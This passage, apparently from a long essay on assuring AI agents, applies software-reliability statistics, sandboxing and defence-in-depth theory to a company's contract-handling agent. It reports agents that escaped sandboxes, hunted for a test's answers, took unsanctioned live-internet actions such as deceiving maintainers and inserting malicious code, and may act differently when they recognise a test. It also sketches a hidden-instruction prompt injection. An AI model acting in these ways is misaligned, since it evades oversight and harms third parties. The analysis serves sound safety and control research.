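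He recommends a published scale that scores each layer of a sandbox separately, including its network boundary and its handling of passwords. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces its rule and 1 if the confined program can simply ignore the rule. It scores 3 if the operating system's kernel enforces the rule and nobody can remove that rule once it is in place. Anthropic's instruction that Claude had no internet access would presumably have scored 0, because nothing enforced it. These scores would help buyers compare products, but they describe how a barrier works and don't give the probability that it will fail.

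The details support much of this reply. The agents shared login credentials for the package service, monitors were off, and staff let the tests continue after a warning. In *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University points out that the sandbox was never completely cut off from the network. She suggests that companies testing dangerous abilities might have to send engineers to the data centre to plug in directly instead of working through the cloud, and should be able to switch off a model's network access by hand. For the July tests, OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages onto an isolated machine beforehand. The agents would then have had no outside service to exploit, but they could not have installed anything OpenAI had not anticipated.

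The incidents do not show that confinement is impossible, but they give little reason to think that ordinary good practice is enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine will not contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and is a standard way to isolate software. The firm attributes the problem to the amount of code open to attack, which even a harmless feature such as a display increases. Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, argues more generally that a sandbox is itself software with bugs, and that the models inside are getting better at finding bugs.

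A bad configuration is also easier to identify after an escape than before it. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, and the September run escaped after the company had announced stricter controls. Even if a specialist is right that a given agent could be confined, a customer may still have no good grounds for believing that a particular company has confined it. Assurance requires such grounds, and two escapes at a leading AI company within three months are evidence about whether customers have them.

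The boundary must also extend beyond the sandbox. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, by a security researcher, describes seven cases in which restricted coding tools escaped through trusted software outside their sandboxes. It concludes that the boundary must cover every system that can "receive, trust, or act on" an agent's output. For the company, this includes the calendar, the accounting program that opens the agent's spreadsheets, and any supplier's system that acts on the agent's emails.

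Some recent designs make better use of this idea. One that Willison described in November 2026 keeps the agent outside the sandbox and runs the agent's code inside it. A separate program allows connections only to approved addresses and inserts passwords as requests leave, so the code never has the passwords and can't reveal them. The company could protect its mail password this way, but not the contracts, because the agent has to read them to answer questions about them.

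## What testing can and cannot show

The company must let its agent write to suppliers, and it can prove very little about the language model that does the writing. It can still test the agent. Staff could prepare 1,000 tasks like the ones the agent will do, run them with all outgoing mail diverted to a sealed folder, and search the folder for contract text. If they find none, simple arithmetic gives what the company may conclude, but the conditions under which it applies are hard to meet.

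### A thousand clean tests

Let p be the probability that the agent leaks contract text on any one task, and suppose the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of tasks as the later work. One test shows no leak with probability 1 − p, so n tests in a row show no leak with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. We can find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

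(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After a large number n of tests without a failure, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent's failure probability is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

For 1,000 tests the limit is 0.299 per cent, or about 1 in 334. If the agent then did a million tasks, which would take 500 days at 2,000 a day, a failure rate just under the limit would produce almost 3,000 leaks. The agent may leak far less often, or never, but 1,000 clean tests are not enough to tell.

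| Tests without a leak | Failure probability is below (95% confidence) | Average number of leaks in a million tasks at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even if the failure probability is at the limit in the last row, the chance of at least one leak in a million tasks is 63 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the company would need a failure probability below about 1 in 19.5 million. It would need about 58 million tests without a failure to support that figure.

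*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the rule in the form that safety engineers use. To claim a failure probability below 10^−x, they need 3 × 10^x demands without failure for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 × 10^x for 99 per cent. To claim that its mail filter fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the company needs 30,000 demands without failure for 95 per cent confidence, or 46,000 for 99 per cent. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more tests, but claiming a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many.

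One leak among the 1,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.47 per cent. The company would presumably then change the agent to prevent the leak, but the changed agent is a different system, so the count has to start again.

### Conditions on the tests

Ladkin wrote his paper after someone in industry asked him how to apply the statistical annex of the safety standard IEC 61508. He concluded that the annex was not a helpful guide, largely because it omits most of what non-experts need to know about when the mathematics applies.

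One condition is that future inputs must have the same distribution as the test inputs. If the company tests with last year's contracts and then signs its first contract with a defence ministry, the old results are weak evidence about the new work. The program must also start each task in the same state, or earlier tasks may affect later ones. The annex recommends its method for operating systems, but Ladkin considers that use close to infeasible. An operating system carries information forward from start-up to shut-down, so the whole session counts as one input, and the same session almost never happens twice. An agent that remembers earlier conversations has the same problem unless the company clears its memory before every task.

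Unnoticed influences can also make test results unreliable. In one assessment that Ladkin describes, a developer assured the assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

For the limit to hold, the testers must also detect every failure. If the company's staff notice only half of the leaks, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean tests doubles to about 0.6 per cent. If they never recognise a clause that the agent has thoroughly reworded, the tests put no limit on leaks of that kind.

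Independence is easy to lose when people write tests in bulk. Suppose the 1,000 tasks come from 50 templates with 20 variations each, and all variations of a template give the same result. The company then effectively has 50 independent tests, and the limit rises to 5.8 per cent.

### A billion hours without failure

Aviation engineers worked with these numbers long before anyone tested AI agents. A common requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That is the chance for a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

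They asked what an observer should expect after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. They assumed that failures arrive at an unknown but constant rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. The probability that the program survives another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, and a 10 per cent chance of running for 9,000 more. For a 95 per cent chance of getting through a given period, it must first have run without failure for 19 times as long. An even chance of running for a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

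Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion by a different statistical method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system at exactly that level would have an expected time to first failure of 1,141,550 years on one machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines tested at once. One failure would also be far too little data for a good estimate.

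### Why debugging slows down

As developers fix the faults found in testing, we can try to measure how fast a program improves and project the trend forward. Littlewood and Strigini did this with failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold, while total running time had grown nearly twelvefold.

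Faults that cause frequent failures show up early in testing, and developers remove them. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and another long run without failure may be the only way to rule this out. This difficulty is probably worse for a language model, because developers usually correct its behaviour by training it further or rewriting its instructions, and either may change how it handles unrelated tasks.

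Butler and Finelli projected how the reliability of six experimental programs would improve as faults were repaired. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent across six recorded stages of repair. If that rate continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the projected time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

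### How far the limits can move

Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test case takes a tenth of a second to run, testers can cover enough inputs in 16 days. They thought such systems were unusual in their field. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, and checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

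The company's agent is closer to the exception. If a task takes a minute and the company runs 1,000 copies at once, it could complete three million tests in 50 hours, enough to support a claim that the failure probability is below one in a million. Writing three million realistic tasks and checking every result for disguised contract text would be harder.

When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, they noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results were completely trustworthy. The company would probably use another AI model to judge three million messages, and that model might miss the same kinds of rewording that the agent produces.

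Their review also corrects a common misreading of the 1993 paper, which other writers often cited as having set a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. They replied that they had set no such limit, and that it would be absurd to apply one to systems ranging from a few lines of code in a nuclear plant to an air traffic control network. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. They were discouraged, though, that requirements were rising faster than the means of checking them. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

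Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that measuring reliability will not always be practical but argues that it is possible in at least one important case. He is concerned that standards will leave measurement out because it is not always practical, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Evidence from before the tests

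Regulators can certify aircraft without 115,000 years of testing because testing is only part of their evidence. Engineers also analyse the design and code to show that the software has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how, with this earlier analysis, the same test results can support a stronger claim through a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start with a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. This one is conservative because it assumes the least favourable case consistent with the starting belief.

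Suppose engineers have studied the company's mail filter and are 95 per cent confident that it has no faults. If they are right, it will pass every test. If they are wrong, it fails on each task with some unknown probability p. After n clean tests, the chance that the next 10n tasks are also clean is

[0.95 + 0.05(1 − p)^(11n)] / [0.95 + 0.05(1 − p)^n].

Since nobody knows p, we choose the value that gives the next 10,000 tasks the lowest chance of being clean. For 1,000 tests, this value is about 1 in 4,100, and the chance is 96 per cent. A fault that causes failures much more often would probably have appeared in the tests, and one that causes them much less often would probably stay hidden for the next 10,000 tasks. An observer with no starting opinion would put the chance of 10,000 clean tasks at only 9 per cent.

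This agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby, who state that engineers with such confidence can expect ten times as many failure-free hours as they have tested. But most of the benefit comes from the earlier analysis. Engineers who are 95 per cent sure that the filter has no faults must already give it at least a 95 per cent chance of completing any number of tasks without failure, so in the worst case the tests add little more than one percentage point. If they are only 50 per cent sure before testing, the worst-case chance of no failures after testing falls to about 60 per cent.

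Littlewood and Strigini warn against basing this starting confidence on a developer's reputation. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A supplier whose last ten filters all met their requirements still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing with the eleventh. Even this estimate assumes that the new filter is comparable to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

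### Deploying in stages

Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the initial testing further with a procedure they call bootstrapping, in which a system enters service with only enough evidence for its first period of use. An aircraft type may need a billion safe hours over its lifetime, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so confidence for 100,000 hours might be enough to begin. With the tenfold gain, this takes 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks on ten machines. Each year's experience then supports the claim for a larger fleet the next year.

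The company could do something similar by letting the agent handle one department's contracts for three months, then two departments', and so on. It should start with the department whose contracts would do the least damage if they leaked, because the first department would bear the risk that testing had not ruled out. The company would also need to be able to detect leaks, because three months without a reported leak is evidence only if someone would have noticed one.

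The argument assumes that the system stays the same from one stage to the next. If the supplier replaces the language model after two months, the company's earlier experience was with a different product. The company could refuse updates during a stage, but the older model may have security flaws that the updates would have fixed.

### Why a language model may not qualify

Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems with AI components may not qualify for conservative Bayesian inference. The 95 per cent confidence depends on understanding the system almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

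The stronger argument starts from some confidence that the system has no faults, but hardly anyone would believe that a large language model would never reveal a contract, whatever the input. If the probability of having no faults is zero, the least favourable case gives no useful figure for future tasks. The company can still use the 3/n limit, which does not depend on any belief about faults. For the model, it must therefore run many more tests or accept a weaker claim, and it should keep the stronger argument for the filter.

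### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All the calculations above assume that tests and later tasks are drawn at random from the same source, which is not true of an attacker's inputs. In Ladkin's example from safety engineering, a particular combination of input values switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The software's operating records will usually not contain that combination, so it appears highly reliable. An insider who knows the combination could keep the software out of action almost continuously.

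A flaw in the agent that ordinary tests almost never reveal may still be easy for an attacker to exploit, like the mail filter's one-in-a-million formatting defect. The company therefore needs to know whether any request can make the agent reveal a contract, and how much work it takes to find such a request.

Software can still have exploitable flaws after very heavy use. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, one person broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Böhme (2024) notes in *Guarantees in Security* that about 3.5 billion people use Chrome alone. No company could run a test programme that large, yet all that browsing had not led anyone to fix the flaws he used.

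The company can hire people to attack the agent, and it learns more about security from 1,000 failed attacks than from 1,000 ordinary tasks. But the 3/n rule doesn't apply to these attacks, because the next attacker won't pick a method at random from the ones the hired team tried. The company learns that a team with a certain skill and budget did not succeed, which is informative if it expects attackers of about that strength. The Common Criteria grade attackers on similar measures.

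Testers also look only for failures they have thought of. Böhme describes an image-cropping tool that Google added to Android in 2018. It marked the unwanted part of an image as cropped but left the data in the file, so someone who cropped a card number out of a picture and shared the picture also shared the number. Researchers reported the flaw in 2023. Anyone could have checked for it in minutes, but the rule that cropping must remove the data became obvious only afterwards.

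Böhme argues that we must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. His examples show that each kind of blind spot occurs in practice, so the assumption is a sensible default, though they can't prove it for every system. He advises treating each successful attack as evidence against the testing method as well as the product. Developers should fix the flaw, find out why their method missed it, change the method, and look for the next flaw. He agrees that this process never ends in a guarantee, but thinks it can steadily narrow the gap between what engineers have verified and how the real system behaves.

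### Whether observation can show that a system is secure

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, because a successful attack may not have happened yet. Nobody can therefore refute a claim that a system is insecure, although one successful attack would confirm it. For example, Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that the password will eventually be guessed.

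By the same reasoning, one successful attack refutes the claim that a set of security measures is enough, but no observation can refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary. That would require a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure. Security advice therefore tends to accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no event can justify removing one. Herley cites a calculation that someone following the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

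He recommends stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, the claim "Without a monitor, the agent is unsafe" becomes testable when restated as "Of 100 companies that run this agent without a monitor, at least five will find a leak within a year," provided that the companies have a reliable way of finding leaks. The same standard applies to claims that AI can be controlled and to claims that it cannot. An agent's clean record does not refute the claim that it will eventually escape control, so people who make that claim need other support for it and should say what they expect to happen and by when.

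In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) object to making refutation the test of good security research. They are criticizing a later survey by Herley and Paul van Oorschot. Spring and colleagues argue that philosophers of science abandoned this standard decades ago, and that researchers in fields such as biology mostly explain how things work instead of trying to refute logical statements. They want security researchers to combine case studies, experiments and models, each of which limits the conclusions that can plausibly be drawn from the others.

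Evidence can count without being a decisive refutation. If engineers find that an agent has no path to the network, that is a good reason to expect no leaks over the network, whatever the test record. But Herley's 2016 paper explicitly takes no side on what makes a claim scientific. Its central point is that a finite record cannot exclude a later failure, which is true whether or not only refutations count as evidence. The zero-failure limit avoids this problem because it only limits the failure rate for a stated kind of task, at a stated confidence.

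### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In summer 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) unintentionally produced figures on how often agents exceed their instructions. AISI (2026) reports that it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions. Information Security Buzz reports that they included attempts to deceive software maintainers and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison, the attempts failed and the Institute knows of no real-world harm.

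Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent. The exact 95 per cent interval extends from 4.0 per cent, the rate at which ten or more such runs would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, to 14.6 per cent, the rate at which ten or fewer would. If the runs were independent and alike, the data would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 run in 25 to 1 in 7.

The Institute used seven models, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some. The pooled figure is therefore not the rate for any particular model. If each model had about 17 runs, a model that took no unsanctioned actions in those runs could still have a rate as high as 16 per cent by the zero-failure formula. The rate for the worst model might be several times the pooled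 figure.

The conditions were also unusual. The agents' task was to solve a hacking challenge, they had access to the public internet, and the testers had switched off some of the safety mechanisms. Neither model was on sale in the form tested, and the Institute urges caution in interpreting the results. The company can't use 8.2 per cent as an estimate for an agent that has its safeguards on and answers questions about contracts. The runs do show that some current models will act against real targets without permission under these conditions, and one such run would have been enough to show this.

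They also show how hard it is to detect every failure. The activity began on 25 July. The Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Had the transfers looked more ordinary, the testers might have recorded some of those ten runs as clean.

### Agents that recognise a test

Ordinary software behaves better during testing only if its developers have programmed it to. An AI agent might recognize a test because the suppliers have invented names, the contracts are oddly short or no one ever replies to its emails. If it then behaves differently, its probability of failure is no longer the same in tests as in real work. The company can't then rely on the 3/n rule, whose main condition is that the two probabilities are equal.

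Suppose the agent leaks no contracts in 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them as tests. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it thinks a task is real, so the upper limit on its leak rate for such tasks rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If it recognises all 1,000, the company learns nothing about how it behaves when it thinks a task is real. Running more tests of the same kind will not help much, because the agent will recognise most of those as well.

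The incidents of July 2026 show that agents form beliefs about whether they are being tested and act on them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to OpenAI's test, so they evidently knew they were taking one. In Anthropic's misconfigured exercises, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and treated real companies as part of it. The error can go either way, since an agent that mistakes real work for a test may be less careful than usual. But neither incident included a comparison with the same agent doing the same task while believing it was real, so we can't tell from them how much the belief changes an agent's behavior.

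The company can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying last month's real requests with the real contracts and sending the agent's replies to the sealed folder instead of the suppliers. It could also mix a few tests into each day's ordinary work. If the agent leaks more often in the replayed requests than in the invented ones, the invented tests were too easy to pass or too easy to spot. Finding no difference is reassuring but less conclusive than finding one, because the agent may have recognised both kinds of test.

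Staged deployment avoids part of the problem, because the first department's contracts are real. But it still relies on the agent behaving the same way at every stage. An agent that could tell that the minor contracts were a trial might leak nothing for three months, then start leaking once it had access to the valuable ones.

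## How partial controls combine and how far they lower risk

The company can't prove much about its language model or close every channel out of the agent's compartment, and its tests support only modest claims. But it has several control measures, and a contract leaks only if every measure in its path fails on the same occasion. Engineers call this defence in depth. It helps less if the measures tend to fail together.

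### When failure probabilities multiply

Suppose the mail filter misses one attempted leak in 100. Suppose the monitor also inspects outgoing messages and misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, a leak gets past both with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 attempts. A third measure of the same quality would make it once in a million.

Independence here means that the monitor is equally likely to fail on a message whether or not the filter failed on it. Suppose instead that both use the same program to extract text from attachments, and that one attempted leak in 1,000 is in a format this program can't read. Both measures miss all of these leaks. Each may still miss one leak in 100 overall, so testing either one alone gives the same result as before, but about 11 leaks in 10,000 now get past both. The shared program is a common cause, a single weakness that makes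 several measures fail together.

The temptation to multiply is greatest where requirements are strictest. Nobody can test one flight-control program for a billion hours, so in the late 1970s researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote of their answers. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, gives the naive calculation, by which three versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together only once in a billion. (Two failures are enough to lose a majority vote, so the same reasoning gives about three in a million for the vote.)

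### Twenty-seven programs for one job

By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, but no experiment had been designed to test whether such programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which uses radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from California. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more random cases and compared its answers with those of another program that had already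 been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail on the same case about 127 times in the million tests if their failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. The count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

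One of the Virginia programs failed 71 times, and two of the California programs failed on all 71 of those cases, so similar teaching at one university does not explain the result. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. The student with the most professional experience of this kind of software made several of the shared mistakes.

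These programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all written for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson wrote that they did not know whether the result would extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment despite this caveat. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that later experiments also found that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

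The review also highlights a more encouraging part of the original results, in which Knight and Leveson calculated how every possible group of three programs would have performed with a majority vote. On average, the groups failed about a tenth as often as a single program. By my arithmetic from the published failure counts, they would have been more than 600 times better than a single program if the programs had failed independently. Voting therefore helped, but far less than multiplying the programs' failure rates would suggest. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

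### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programs that fail on x, among all the programs that people might write for the job. A program picked at random then fails on a random input with a probability equal to the average of θ. If we pick two programs separately, both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

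P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average over inputs and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another.

The first term on the right is what we get by multiplying. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult, which is hard to believe of any real task. Otherwise, two programs picked this way do not fail independently.

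Suppose that versions fail 10 per cent of the time on a difficult 1 per cent of inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs overall. Two versions can fail together only on the difficult inputs, where they do so 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, or once in 10,000 inputs overall. That is a hundred times the one in a million we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. Once we see one version fail, we know that the input is difficult, so the chance that the other fails rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

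| Where versions fail | One version fails | Two fail together | Three fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time on every input | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 10% of the time on 1% of inputs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Always, on 0.1% of inputs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Testing a single version can't show which of these rows applies. In the middle row, each extra version still cuts the failure rate tenfold, which may be well worth the money, but in the bottom row extra versions don't lower it at all.

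Majority voting can make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some input, a vote among three programs picked at random will fail on it 64.8 per cent of the time, and larger votes will fail more often.

The same model applies to the company's filter and monitor if some leaks are harder to spot than others. Both should catch a clause copied word for word but may miss a summary in another language. An attacker who knows which inputs are difficult can send only those and, in the middle row, get past two measures once in 100 attempts instead of once in 10,000.

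### Making control measures deliberately different

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers work in broadly the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if managers require different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and

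P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose that the filter and the monitor each fail 10 per cent of the time on 1 per cent of messages, and never on the rest. If these are the same messages, both fail on 1 message in 10,000, as before. If only half of them are the same, both fail on 1 in 20,000, and if none are, the two never fail together. In theory, then, methods deliberately made different can fail together less often than independent ones. Littlewood found in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the same is true of hardware.

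Engineers can rarely count on a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated one from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real project. They still expect some benefit from forcing teams to work differently, because teams with different methods are unlikely to find exactly the same things hard.

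The benefit of using different methods may not outweigh the drawbacks. If the second method is much less reliable than the first, a pair built with both may be worse than a pair built with the first alone. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Separate teams working from the same mistaken requirement would all build the wrong thing.

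So the company should test its measures together. If it sends 30,000 realistic attempted leaks through the filter and the monitor and none gets past both, the zero-failure rule supports the claim that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for attempts of that kind, without assuming anything about how the two are related. Joint testing does not help with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that aircraft need, because observing such rare joint failures would take as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

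AI has revived interest in N-version programming by making programs cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to produce many versions from one specification. This removes most of the cost that held the method back, but if one model writes every version, its recurring errors are a further common cause of failure. Using models from several developers should help, though perhaps not much if they were trained on similar code.

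### Pairing a complicated component with a simple one

Multiplication is sound for one kind of pair. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) took the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so its engineers might reasonably claim that its design is perfect, meaning that it will never fail because of a design fault, however long it runs.

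Let p_A be the probability that the complicated system A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system B is imperfect. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. Even so,

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The multiplication works because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. When two ordinary programs face the same input, the failure of one suggests that the input is difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. But B either has a design fault or it doesn't, and if we know p_A and p_B, A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about whether B has one.

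In practice assessors can only estimate p_A and p_B, and one mistake could make both estimates wrong. The most likely such mistake is misunderstanding what the whole system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that such a mistake exists and defeats both systems, which makes the bound C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. They consider 1 in 1,000 plausible for each of p_A and p_B, and 1 in 100,000 for C, which matches the lowest figure that UK nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. These values give a bound of about 1.1 in 100,000.

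Nearly all of that bound comes from C. If engineers made p_A and p_B each ten times smaller, the bound would fall only from 1.1 to about 1.001 in 100,000. Past a certain point, spending money on rechecking the requirements reduces risk more than spending it on improving either component.

The company could treat the agent as A and a simple gate between it and the network as B. But B is perfect only if it never fails at its job, and the eight-word filter lets summaries through even if its code has no bugs. A gate that releases only a few standard replies to approved addresses has a better claim to being perfect, though the choice of reply can still leak a little information.

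An attacker who can reliably make the agent misbehave raises p_A to 1, so the bound becomes roughly C + p_B. If p_B is 1 in 1,000, that is the chance that the gate has any flaw at all, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the gate does have a flaw, the pessimistic assumption is that every attack succeeds.

A second component that can stop the system can also stop it by mistake. Littlewood and Rushby include the harm from false alarms in their estimate of total risk, since an unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive and may itself be dangerous. If each of four measures wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the agent's 2,000 daily messages, staff may have to deal with up to 80 blocked messages a day and will probably start approving them without reading them.

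### Whether alignment techniques fail together

AI developers also rely on defence in depth when they train models. They commonly use several alignment techniques, which are methods meant to ensure that an AI system does not cause harm, because none is dependable enough alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these techniques would fail in the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If the failures always coincide, the probability is still 1 in 10, which is worse than relying on one technique that fails 1 time in 100.

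Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The techniques include training on human ratings of a model's answers, having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Some failure modes affect only one technique. Debate, for instance, may fail if true claims are no easier to defend than false ones. Dung and Mai concentrate on general failure modes, such as a sudden jump in capabilities that takes a system beyond the level at which a technique works.

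Another general failure mode is that developers may be unwilling or unable to accept the "safety tax", which is what they must give up, often in performance, to make a system safe. This is an unusual kind of common-cause failure, because a developer in a hurry may leave out several safety layers at once.

Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation. They reason from the literature and do not measure failure rates. Even with an accurate list of shared failure modes, we would not know how often techniques fail together. In the middle row of the table above, the versions share all their difficult inputs, yet adding a second version still cuts failures tenfold. The remaining protection depends on how likely each technique is to fail once the shared condition arises, and nobody has measured that for a sudden jump in capabilities.

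Their advice on research is still sound. A technique that fails fairly often, but in different conditions from the rest, may add more safety than a better technique that fails when the others do. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, but they regard these as promising layers because they work so differently from training. The company's folder permissions, for example, restrict the agent in the same way whether or not its training worked.

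Some layers are hard to combine. Debate, for example, assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in one process, but most developers now train the abilities first and adjust the model's behaviour afterwards.

### Prompt injection as a common cause

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read. A supplier's invoice might contain a line in white text telling the company's AI agent to attach a competitor's contract to its reply. The agent may follow that instruction because it receives the company's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text.

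The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database always treats the text as data.

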